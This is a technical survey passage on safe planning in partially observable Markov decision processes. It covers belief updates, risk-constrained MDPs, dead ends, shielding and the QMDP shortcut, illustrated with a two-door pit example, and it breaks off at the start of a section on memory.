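# Safe planning under partial observability: avoiding fatal states when the state is hidden and the model is incomplete

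## Background: states, observations and beliefs

Safe planning under partial observability means choosing actions that reach a goal and avoid fatal states when the agent cannot directly observe which state it is in. A fatal state is one after which nothing more can be done. The subject overlaps with artificial intelligence, operations research and control theory, and it comes up wherever sensors are poor and some mistakes are irreversible. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, describe a robot that detects obstacles through a noisy sensor. If the robot treats every reading as correct, it may eventually make a disastrous decision. Bridge inspection poses a similar problem, because engineers must close the bridge to inspect it, which costs money, and the inspection can still miss a flaw.

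Most work on planning under partial observability starts from the Markov decision process, which assumes that the agent observes the state directly, and then adds imperfect sensors to the model.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice in which the agent sees the current state at every step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, the standard introduction for artificial intelligence researchers, define it by four items:

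- a finite set S of states;
- a finite set A of actions;
- a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that T and R depend only on the current state and action, so knowing how the agent reached that state would not improve predictions of the next state or reward. In an MDP, an action's effects may be uncertain, but the agent always knows its current state.

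A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state. To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and the usual choice is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, offer three readings of it: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. The value of policy π in state s then satisfies

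V_π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) V_π(s′),

which is the reward now plus the discounted average value of wherever the action leads. Putting the best action in place of π(s) gives the Bellman equation for the optimal value V*:

V*(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ].

Howard proved that some single policy is optimal from every starting state. One way to find it is value iteration, which sets all values to zero and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation until they settle. Since there are finitely many states, the values fit in a table. Value is an average over outcomes and differs from a policy's risk, which is the probability that following the policy ever leads to a fatal state.

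### Hidden states and the need for memory

*A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) extends Howard's frog example by adding fog over the pond, so the frog no longer knows which pad it is on but can gather some information before it jumps. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with a finite set Ω of observations and an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of receiving observation o when action a has just led to state s′. The agent receives o but never sees s′.

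*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) distinguishes two sources of partial observability. The sensor covers only part of the world, so different states can produce the same reading, and it is noisy, so the same state can produce different readings. The observation function models both effects.

An agent that plans as if its latest observation were the state can do very badly, as a small example that Spaan takes from earlier work shows. There are two states, and they look identical. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of 1, while the other action leaves it where it is and gives −1. The two states differ in which action moves the agent. With a discount of 0.95, an agent that could see the state would receive 1 at every step, for a total value of 20. A fixed rule from observation to action must repeat one action forever, because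 there is only one observation. At best, it receives 1 on the first step and −1 on every later step, for a total of −18. Choosing by coin toss at each step gives an expected total of 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions. At worst, it receives −1 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a total of 18.

So the agent needs memory. Storing the whole history of actions and observations would be enough, but the history grows without limit, and a planner would have to choose an action for every possible history.

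### The belief and how to update it

The way out is to keep a probability for each state instead of a record of events. A belief b is the probability distribution over hidden states, given all actions and observations so far and the distribution the agent started with; b(s) is the probability of state s. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

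b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum adds up the probability of arriving in s′ from each state s the agent might have been in. The factor O(s′, a, o) then weights the result by how likely the observation o is when action a leads to s′. The denominator, Pr(o | a, b), is the total probability of seeing o, which equals the numerator summed over all s′. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

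The calculation has two steps, prediction (the sum) and then correction (the weighting), and the order matters. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), whose preprint *Belief-State Engine* attaches this kind of update to a language model, point out that skipping the prediction gives a wrong belief whenever the action can change the state. They report that an earlier version of their algorithm made this mistake.

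An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both steps. Four cells lie in a row from west to east, and the third is the goal. The agent can tell whether it is at the goal, but the other three cells look alike. The action EAST moves the agent one cell east with probability 0.9 and one cell west with probability 0.1, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells.

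| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after EAST | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correction: goal not seen | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second EAST, goal again not seen | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

Because the agent does not observe the goal, the probability of cell 3 drops from the predicted one third to zero. The other probabilities are scaled up in proportion so that they sum to one. After two moves the agent is probably at the east wall, but every cell except the goal still has a nonzero probability.

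### Why the belief is enough

Replacing a history with a belief discards information, but none that would help the agent choose better actions. Suppose two agents with different histories hold the same belief b. For any action a, both have the same expected reward, Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), and the same probability, Pr(o | a, b), of each next observation o. The update formula computes the next belief from b, a and o alone, so if both agents take the same action and receive the same observation, they will again hold the same belief. The same argument then applies to every later step.

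Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, show that a summary of the history loses nothing needed for planning if it is sufficient to predict both the expected reward of each action and its own next value. The belief meets both conditions, but a fixed window of the last few observations generally does not, and neither does the single most probable state. For example, an agent that gives a location 51% probability and one that gives it 99% have the same best guess, but the first should probably look for a landmark before doing anything else.

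The result dates from the 1960s. Monahan credits Striebel with proving it for a wide class of control problems, and lists Åström (*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, 1965) among those who formulated the problem at about the same time.

### A POMDP as an MDP over beliefs

If the belief carries everything relevant, then the belief can play the part of the state. The result is the belief MDP. Its states are beliefs and its actions are those of the POMDP. Its reward for action a in belief b is the average Σ_s b(s) R(s, a). From b, action a leads to the belief that the update formula gives for observation o, with probability Pr(o | a, b). The agent always knows its own belief, so this is an ordinary, fully observable MDP, and the Bellman equation carries over:

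V*(b) = max_a [ Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | a, b) V*(b′) ],

where b′ is the updated belief after a and o. An optimal policy for the belief MDP is optimal for the original problem. It also needs no special rule for gathering information. Looking or listening is an action like any other, and its worth shows up in the values of the beliefs it leads to.

Even two hidden states give infinitely many beliefs, because the probability assigned to one of them can be any number between 0 and 1, so no table can hold a value for every belief. However, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman note in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that an action has at most as many successor beliefs as there are observations. Over a fixed number of steps, the optimal value also has a convenient shape, made of finitely many flat pieces. The general problem is still far harder than solving an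 MDP. According to Badings and colleagues, a policy with the best expected reward can be computed in polynomial time for an MDP, but computing optimal policies for POMDPs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

The reward in the belief MDP depends on the agent's belief, so the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues raise this problem and answer that the agent cannot deceive itself, because the update uses a correct model of the transitions (T) and observations (O), so the belief matches the true probabilities. Having a correct model is a strong condition. Every term in the update formula comes from T, O or the previous belief, and Monahan states that a POMDP takes everything as known except the current state. If T or O is wrong, the update still produces a belief, but that belief can assign high probability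 to the wrong state.

### The two-door example

An agent stands before two closed doors. Behind one of them is a pit, on the left or on the right with probability 0.5 each. The agent has four actions:

- Opening the left door, or opening the right door. The door without the pit gives +10 and ends the task. The door with the pit is fatal, and where a method needs a score for that outcome, the score is −100.
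- Listening, which costs 1 and produces a report, "left" or "right", that names the pit door correctly with probability 0.85.
- Waiting, which costs 0.5 and gives no information.

The discount is 0.95. Neither listening nor waiting moves the pit.

The example adapts the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues used to explain POMDP policies and which Chattopadhayay and Halder still use as a test. The original has a tiger instead of a pit, with the same rewards for opening and listening and the same 0.85 probability that listening indicates the correct door. It has no waiting action, and after the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues. Here the task ends when the agent opens a door, because a fatal state has to be final.

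Until the agent opens a door there are two hidden states, and one number describes the belief. Let p be the probability that the pit is behind the door the agent thinks safe. Suppose the report is "left", so that the right door now looks safer. Listening moves nothing, so the prediction step leaves the belief alone, and the correction gives

p = (0.15 × 0.5) / (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) = 0.15.

A second "left" report starts from 0.15 instead of 0.5:

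p = (0.15 × 0.15) / (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85) = 0.0225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.030.

A third lowers p to about 0.0055. The last column below is the belief MDP's reward for opening the safer-looking door immediately, 10(1 − p) − 100p.

| Agreeing reports | Probability that the pit is behind the door thought safe | Expected score of opening it now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 15% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 3.0% | +6.7 |
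| 3 | 0.55% | +9.4 |

Each agreeing report divides the odds of a pit behind that door by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each contrary report multiplies them by the same factor. The reports "left, right, left" therefore produce the same belief as a single "left", so the agent needs to remember only which side has more reports and by how many. However large that lead grows, p never reaches zero, so both pit positions stay in the belief support, the set of states with probability above zero. The calculation assumes that errors are independent between reports, as the observation function implies. If the sensor repeated the same error every time, the second and third reports would add no information.

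The values of these policies follow from the Bellman equation. An agent that could see the pit would open the other door immediately and score 10. An agent that waits forever avoids the pit but never finishes, and its value is −0.5/(1 − 0.95) = −10. From an even starting belief, opening a door at a lead of two reports is worth about 3.3. Waiting for a lead of three is worth about 3.8, which is optimal.

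In the tiger problem, the optimal policy stops listening at a lead of two. At a discount of 0.95, the restart accounts for the difference, because listening again also postpones all later rounds. The required lead also depends heavily on the sensor. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the sensor's reliability from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rose from two to five.

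## Fatal states and what MDP planning assumes is known

In the two-door example, falling into the pit scores −100. That number determines how much evidence the agent gathers before it opens a door, but nothing in the problem implies what it should be. Ordinary MDPs have the same difficulty.

Suppose an action wins 10 with probability 1 − r and is fatal with probability r, and the alternative is to stop with nothing. If a fatal outcome scores −C, the action has an expected score of 10(1 − r) − Cr. An agent that maximises expected score therefore takes it whenever

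r < 10 / (10 + C).

| Penalty C | Highest risk accepted for a prize of 10 | Highest risk accepted for a prize of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.50% |

In the two-door example, opening a door becomes a good bet only at the second agreeing report, which cuts the risk from 15% to 3.0%, below the 9.1% in the first row. But a designer who wants to cap the risk at 1% has to work backwards to a penalty of about 1,000, and recalculate it whenever the prize changes.

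Repetition makes this worse. If the agent can take the same action up to ten times, with r = 5% each time and a penalty of 100, the best plan without discounting is to take it every time. Each gamble is within the 9.1% limit, but the agent dies with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The penalty affects whether each gamble is worth taking, but it doesn't cap the total probability of death. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that even a collision penalty of −100 can fail if the designer scales it wrongly or the learned value function extrapolates poorly.

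The alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and directly limit the probability of entering a fatal state. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, did this for finite MDPs. He called this probability the policy's risk and looked for the best policy whose risk stays below a threshold chosen by the user.

### Risk as a second value function

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) developed the idea in full in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. Their motivating example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in the same number when human lives are at stake.

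They call fatal states error states and write Φ for the set of them. Every state in Φ is terminal, so the agent's control ends there. Other terminal states, such as goals, are harmless. The risk of policy π from state s is

ρ_π(s) = Pr(the agent ever enters Φ, starting from s and following π).

It is 1 in a fatal state and 0 in a harmless terminal state. Everywhere else it depends on the policy.

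MDP algorithms work with sums of rewards, so Geibel and Wysotzki turn this probability into a sum. They add a dummy state that follows every terminal state. Moving from a fatal state to the dummy state incurs a penalty of 1, and every other move incurs 0. A run can incur the penalty at most once, so its total is 1 if it was fatal and 0 if it was not. The average total over all runs therefore equals the risk. They apply the penalty on leaving a fatal state rather than on entering it so that a run that starts in a fatal state also has a risk of 1.

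In every non-terminal state, the risk then satisfies

ρ_π(s) = Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) ρ_π(s′).

This is the value equation for a policy with no immediate reward and no discount. With a discount of 0.95, a fatal state that the agent is certain to enter in 20 steps would count as a risk of only 0.36 rather than 1.

### Maximising value under a risk limit

With two value functions in hand, the planning problem becomes

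maximise V_π subject to ρ_π(s) ≤ ω for every state s of interest.

Here ω is the risk threshold, and V_π is the policy's value averaged over the possible starting states. The states of interest may be a single starting state or all the non-terminal ones. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. If ω is too strict, no feasible policy exists, and the planner can report this to the user. A planner that uses a penalty instead always returns some policy.

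An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, but under a risk limit the optimal policy may depend on the starting state, change over time or involve chance. In the gamble above, with r = 5% and a limit of 2%, an agent that must always do the same thing has to stop and gets 0, while one that gambles with probability 0.4 has a risk of exactly 2% and wins 3.8 on average. Geibel and Wysotzki search only among policies with one fixed action per state, because these are more efficient to compute and more predictable. They therefore aim for a good feasible policy and may miss the best one.

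The method combines the two value functions with a weight ξ:

V_ξ(s) = ξ V(s) − ρ(s).

It then proceeds as follows.

1. Set ξ to 0, so that only risk counts, and learn the policy with the lowest risk. If even this policy exceeds the threshold, the problem has no solution.
2. Raise ξ by a small amount, which gives value more influence.
3. Learn again, starting from the old estimates. For each action in each state, the agent keeps one estimate of value and one of risk, and updates both after every move. It prefers the action with the highest weighted score, and breaks ties in favour of higher value.
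4. If the risk is still within the threshold, go back to step 2. If it has gone over, stop and use the last policy that met the limit.

If value and risk use the same discount factor, weighting by ξ gives the same optimal policies as adding a penalty of 1/ξ for entering a fatal state. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 2, and a weight of 0 to an infinite penalty. So the algorithm does use a penalty, but the user sets a threshold for acceptable risk instead of choosing the penalty. The algorithm starts with an infinite penalty and lowers it until the risk reaches that threshold.

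Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee convergence for a fixed weight and a finite number of states when value and risk are discounted at the same rate. If only value is discounted, the learning may oscillate. Discounting risk at the same rate prevents this but underestimates the risk, so they suggest learning with the discounted risk and checking the undiscounted risk against the threshold.

### The grid world and the feed tank

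Their first test is a six-by-six grid in which the left column and the bottom row are fatal. One goal is in the corner farthest from the fatal cells, and the other touches fatal cells on two sides. Each move goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the risk threshold is 13%.

The minimum-risk policy keeps all 25 non-fatal cells below the threshold by sending the agent from some cells to the more distant goal, and its mean value is 0.442. The maximum-value policy reaches 0.46 but pushes two cells over the threshold. The algorithm stops at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two, which also keeps all 25 cells below the threshold. Because the two extremes differ by only about 4% in value, the grid illustrates how the method works but is a poor test of how much it gains.

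In the second test, a tank feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances and works best at a steady inflow of 0.8. A controller sets the tank's outflow over 16 time steps, while the flow into the tank varies at random. The tank's level starts at 0.4, and leaving the range from 0.25 to 0.75 counts as fatal. The controller's penalty is the squared deviation of the outflow from 0.8, summed over the run.

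Li and colleagues solved this problem in 2002 by mathematical optimisation, assuming Gaussian random inflows. Their solution is a schedule of outflows fixed in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained two kinds of controller, one that receives the tank level and one that receives only the time and its own past actions. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over ten training runs.

| Controller | Cost at a 20% risk limit | Cost at a 10% risk limit |
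|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, level observed | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, level hidden | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The learned controller that observes the level performs clearly best, but it uses information that a fixed schedule cannot. Without that information, learning does better than the optimisation at the looser limit and worse at the tighter one, so most of the gain seems to come from observing the state. The advantage of learning is that it applies to more problems, since it needs neither Gaussian inflows nor known equations. In a harder version, where the concentrations of the two substances also had to stay within bounds and followed a distribution with two peaks, the lowest risk it attained was 6.2%, so a user who asked for 5% would have got no feasible policy.

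Both tank controllers use neural networks to estimate value and risk because the tank has too many possible states for a table. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that this removes any guarantee in advance. One can only measure the risk of the finished policy, as they did with 1,000 test runs for each controller.

### Variance and dead ends

Much of the literature on decision-making uses "risk" for the variability of the return, which is different from the probability of reaching a fatal state. In the tank example, a controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 has zero cost on every run, so its return has no variance. But with average inflows, the level climbs to 0.74 after four steps, just under the limit of 0.75, and slightly higher inflows make the tank overflow. Geibel and Wysotzki tried an earlier algorithm with an adjustable aversion to bad returns on the tank. Changing the setting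 made no difference because constant outflow already had the best possible return in both the best and the worst case.

Dead ends are closer to fatal states, and the two often coincide. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. In a task with a goal, every fatal state is a dead end, but a dead end need not be fatal. If both doors in the two-door example locked for good after ten steps, an agent that was still listening would be safe but in a dead end.

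A low risk does not imply a high chance of success. The agent that waits forever has zero risk but never reaches the goal. It is not in a dead end, because it could still open a door. Minimising risk is equivalent to maximising the chance of success only if every run ends either at a goal or in a fatal state.

Kolobov and colleagues study tasks in which the agent pays a cost for each action until it reaches the goal. If some policy reaches the goal for certain from the start, dead ends cause little trouble, because any policy that might get stuck has an infinite expected cost. If every policy might get stuck, all expected costs are infinite and no longer help to choose between policies. Kolobov and colleagues offer two repairs:

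- **A finite penalty.** Someone who misses a concert loses the price of the ticket, so it makes sense to weigh that price against the cost of a faster journey.
- **An infinite penalty.** For climbers on Everest, a death outweighs any saving. The planner first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, and only then minimises the expected cost of the successful runs.

They prove that the two repairs agree once the finite penalty exceeds some threshold. Suppose one action costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. The threshold is then 4, because at that penalty the risky action's expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the safe action's. With any smaller penalty, the planner chooses the risky action.

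This result is also the best argument for using penalties. On 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 was always large enough to produce the safest policy, and solving with it was at least ten times faster than with the infinite penalty. However, Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty. A sufficiently large penalty also gives only the safest policy, which doesn't help a user who would accept a 5% risk for a much lower-cost plan.

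Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, point to a further problem, which is that failing early can save money. In their example, a safe plan always succeeds at a cost of 20. A risky plan succeeds with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after spending 5. With a penalty of 10, the risky plan costs

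0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19

on average, so the planner chooses it, even though it fails more often and costs more when it works.

Adding a limit on the probability of failure does not fully fix this, because the penalty remains in the objective. In one of their tests, a vehicle has to cross a grid where a flat tyre without a spare is a dead end. With a penalty of 50 and a required success rate of at least 15%, the planner returned a policy that succeeded about 94% of the time, because the penalty determined the policy and the limit had no effect.

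Roche and colleagues instead count only the cost of successful runs and let the user set a minimum probability of success. Over 16 test problems, this reduced the cost of successful runs by between 10% and 50% on average compared with the safest policy. They concede that neither of the methods they compared against was designed to minimise that cost. Whether to count the cost of failed runs depends on the application. In their example of firefighting drones, the flight time of a drone that crashes contributes nothing, but an operator who pays for fuel would still want to count it.

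### Fully observed planning in 2025 and 2026

Geibel's problem now belongs to the standard class of constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises one sum while keeping others within limits. Planning researchers have applied the same idea to known MDPs, looking for the highest-value policy among those that keep the probability of reaching a threat state within a limit.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves almost exactly Geibel's version of the problem, with discounted reward and undiscounted risk. Its method gives the agent a risk budget and guarantees that the agent stays within the risk limit while it is still learning.

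It first computes, for every state, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state. Ordinary value iteration approaches this probability from below and would understate the danger if stopped early, so the method uses variants that give an upper bound. The agent starts with a budget equal to the risk limit. Before each move, it decides how much budget it will have in each state the move might lead to. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its own lowest achievable risk. For example, suppose the budget is 5% and a move leads to a calm state with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.1. The agent could assign 2% to the calm state and 32% to the dangerous one, since 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%.

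In six test environments, with risk limits from 0.1% to 5% and up to about 100,000 states, the agent stayed within the limit throughout training. Two widely used alternatives without such a guarantee also seemed to learn to stay within the limit, but neither achieved a good reward in every environment. The guarantee holds only if the safety-relevant part of the model is known in advance, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a strong assumption.

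Planners often add extra information to the state, such as this budget. A limit on the probability of any violation during a run, like the one on the tank, depends on the entire trajectory, so dynamic programming does not apply directly. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) makes it applicable by adding a single non-negative number to the state, which turns the task into a constrained MDP. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) also uses a constrained MDP, for tasks in which the agent must reach a target and avoid unsafe states with a required probability.

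If the user accepts no risk at all, the problem becomes simpler. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, separate fail states, which the agent must never enter, from unsafe states, from which no policy can guarantee to avoid failure. A car travelling too fast to stop before a wall is in an unsafe state some time before the crash. To find these states, a planner can give every fail state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, and then repeat the update

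V(s) ← min_a max_s′ V(s′),

where s′ ranges over the states to which action a might lead. A state gets the value 1 once every available action could lead to a state that already has it. The formula contains no probabilities. A 0.1% chance of failure rules out an action just as a 99% chance does, so the planner needs to know only which transitions are possible.

Working backwards from the fail states in this way takes time proportional to the number of transitions, but it ran out of memory in Schmalz and Jain's tests because a compact problem description can imply exponentially many fail states. So they start from a candidate policy and repair it wherever it proves unsafe. This method settled almost all of their test cases within a second, including problems with up to 80 integer variables. An earlier search method was about as fast on most problems but exponentially slower at confirming safe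 states in a version of the game Flappy Bird, where a bird has to avoid obstacles indefinitely.

### What the planner has to know

These methods give different guarantees, but each uses some or all of four kinds of knowledge: the current state, the possible transitions, their probabilities, and which states are fatal.

| Method | Current state | Possible transitions | Their probabilities | Fatal states |
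|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geibel and Wysotzki | Observed | Met through experience | Never estimated: value and risk learned directly | Signalled by the risk cost |
| Kolobov and colleagues | Observed | Given | Given | Goals given, dead ends computed |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Observed | Given where they affect safety | Given where they affect safety | Given |
| Schmalz and Jain | Observed | Given | Not needed | Given |

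Geibel and Wysotzki's agent learns the probability of a fatal outcome from experience, so it seems to need the least prior knowledge. To estimate that probability, it needs some runs that end fatally, and the experimenter restarts it after each one. These runs do no harm in a simulator, but each would be an explosion in a real chemical plant.

The designer also has to specify which states are fatal. Kolobov and colleagues can compute dead ends from the transitions and goals, but nothing in the transitions distinguishes a pit from a harmless place to stop. The designer has to mark the pit, either directly or through a rule such as treating every transition with a reward below some threshold as fatal. The domain model may lack these labels, the transitions or their probabilities even if the agent observes the state perfectly.

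Every row of the table has the same entry for the current state. In the two-door example, an agent that could see the pit would have all four kinds of knowledge and a risk of zero, so the size of the penalty and the risk limit would not matter. If the pit is hidden, the transitions, their probabilities and the fatal label stay the same, but every policy that ever opens a door has a risk above zero.

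## Why a plan that is safe in every state can fail when the state is hidden

In the two-door example, hiding the pit raises the risk of opening a door at once from zero to 50%. The loss of safety follows in four steps:

1. Which actions are safe depends on the state. Count an action as safe in a state if an agent that sees the state could still reach the goal for certain afterwards without entering a fatal state. With the pit on the left, the safe actions are opening the right door, listening and waiting. With the pit on the right, they are opening the left door, listening and waiting.
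2. The agent must choose one action for all the states it may be in. If two states fit the same history of actions and observations, every policy treats them alike. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, write this condition into their definition of a POMDP strategy.
3. An action can therefore be free of risk only if it is safe in every state of the belief support.
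4. The sets of safe actions may have nothing in common, or nothing that makes progress. Here they share listening and waiting, neither of which opens a door. If the agent could only open doors, they would share nothing.

An agent may be able to reach a goal safely from each of several states, but not when it could be in any of them. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) defines a belief as winning if some policy reaches the goal with probability one and a fatal state with probability zero. An agent that is certain whether the pit is on the left or the right has a winning belief. With a sensor that is right 85% of the time, no belief that gives both sides some probability is winning. However, a policy that wins when the agent could be in any of several states also wins from each of them.

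A task can be safe even when the state is hidden. If a third door never had a pit behind it, the agent could open that door without knowing the state. A sensor that was always right would also make the task safe, since one report would tell the agent which door to open.

However, checking each action separately is not enough. Suppose the two doors stand at the end of a one-way corridor where the agent can neither listen nor wait. Walking in is safe in both states by the definition above, because an agent that saw the pit could still open the other door. But an agent that cannot see the pit has to guess once inside. To find a policy that is jointly safe for several states, a planner must track the whole set of states through every later step.

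### Acting on the most likely state

Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation. The simplest way to adapt an MDP policy instead is to compute the belief and take the action that the policy prescribes for the most probable state. *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces*, a thesis on mobile robots, describes a common version of this. The robot maintains a full probability distribution over its possible positions, but its controller often assumes that a single position, such as the most probable one, is correct. According to the thesis, this can cause serious control errors when uncertainty is high.

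In the two-door example, the MDP policy opens the door without the pit in each state and never listens. At the start the two states are equally likely, so an agent that picks between them at random has a 50% risk of opening the door to the pit. If the designer makes it listen once to break the tie, it opens a door after that one report, with a 15% risk. Its expected score is then about −7.2, compared with 3.8 for the optimal policy.

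The rule does not depend on how reliable the report is. If the sensor is right 65% of the time, the agent still opens a door after one report, at a risk of 35%. If the sensor is right 51% of the time, the risk is 49%.

This kind of control works well enough if the other plausible states call for the same action, or if the agent can undo a mistake. Otherwise, one compromise is to give the planner a measure of the agent's uncertainty. *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots* adds the entropy of the robot's position estimate, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, to the state used for route planning. But entropy doesn't distinguish harmless uncertainty from dangerous uncertainty. A robot that is 85% sure of its position has the same entropy whether the remaining 15% of the probability is on a stretch of floor or at the top of a staircase.

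### QMDP: averaging over the states

A less crude shortcut uses the whole belief. The QMDP method, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced, first solves the MDP as if the state were visible. This gives a score for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′),

where V* is the optimal value in the fully observed MDP. The agent then takes the action with the highest average score, Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a). The belief affects only this average. The V* inside the formula belongs to an agent that sees the next state, so, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains, the method assumes that all partial observability disappears after one step.

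In the two-door example, V* is 10 wherever the pit is. Listening therefore scores −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, and waiting scores −0.5 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.0.

| Action | Pit on the left | Pit on the right | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | −100 | 10 | −45 |
| Open the right door | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Listen | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The agent waits. Waiting gives it no new information, so its belief and the four averages stay the same, and it waits again. It expects a score of 9.0 at every step, but the true value of waiting forever is −10. Three agreeing reports would bring the risk below 0.9%, where opening a door becomes the best action, but the agent never requests a report.

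The agent waits instead of listening because the calculation gives the report no value. After a "left" report, the average future value is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 = 10, and with no report it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. The calculation assumes the agent is about to see the pit anyway, so a hint about its location is of no use. The two actions differ only in their immediate penalty, which is 0.5 smaller for waiting. Even a perfect sensor would not change this. One report would then let the agent finish with no risk, for a value of 8.5, but the agent would still wait because it expects 9.0 from waiting.

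QMDP's errors are always overestimates. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that, from the same starting estimate, a QMDP update never gives a lower value than an exact POMDP update. At the start of the two-door task, QMDP's value estimate is 9.0, while the best possible policy achieves 3.8.

Here the optimism only wastes time, since an agent that waits forever has zero risk. In the corridor it can be fatal. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed prize of 5 at the entrance or walk in without a penalty. QMDP's estimate for walking in is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because it assumes the agent will see the pit once inside. The agent therefore gives up the prize, finds it still cannot see the pit, and has to open a door at a 50% risk.

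### When QMDP does listen

A QMDP agent listens in the version of the tiger problem in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018), according to the paper's own formula. The paper argues that planners of this kind never listen, because listening is never part of an optimal MDP policy. In its version, the right door is worth 100, the wrong one is worth 0, and listening has a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's position. At even odds, opening a door averages 50, while listening scores −1 + 100 = 99.

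An action that is second best in every state can still have the best average, as listening does in the tiger problem. The agent listens because that puts off opening a door with the smallest penalty. QMDP gives the report no value, but the agent receives it anyway and its belief improves. In the usual version of the problem, QMDP opens a door once the risk is below 10%, which happens at a lead of two reports, as in the optimal policy. If the waiting action is removed from the two-door example, QMDP listens there too, until it has a lead of three reports, which is also optimal.

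The tiger problem is therefore a poor test of whether a planner values information. In a case from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent with only one decision left should listen unless it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, even though no later decision can use the report. Listening has a reward of −1, while a blind guess has an expected reward of −45.

QMDP remains popular because it takes little computation. Each pass over the values takes time proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. It also often works. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* reports that several simple methods found near-optimal policies for some extremely small problems. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, describes QMDP as poorly suited to tasks that require explicit information gathering. *Heuristics for Partially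 Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) tests an alternative that estimates the effort that long sequences of information-gathering actions require. It takes longer to compute than QMDP, but the extra time is worthwhile in tasks where gathering information takes significant effort.

### Memory and actions taken for information

An agent that sees the state needs no memory and no reason to look around. Once the state is hidden, it may need both.

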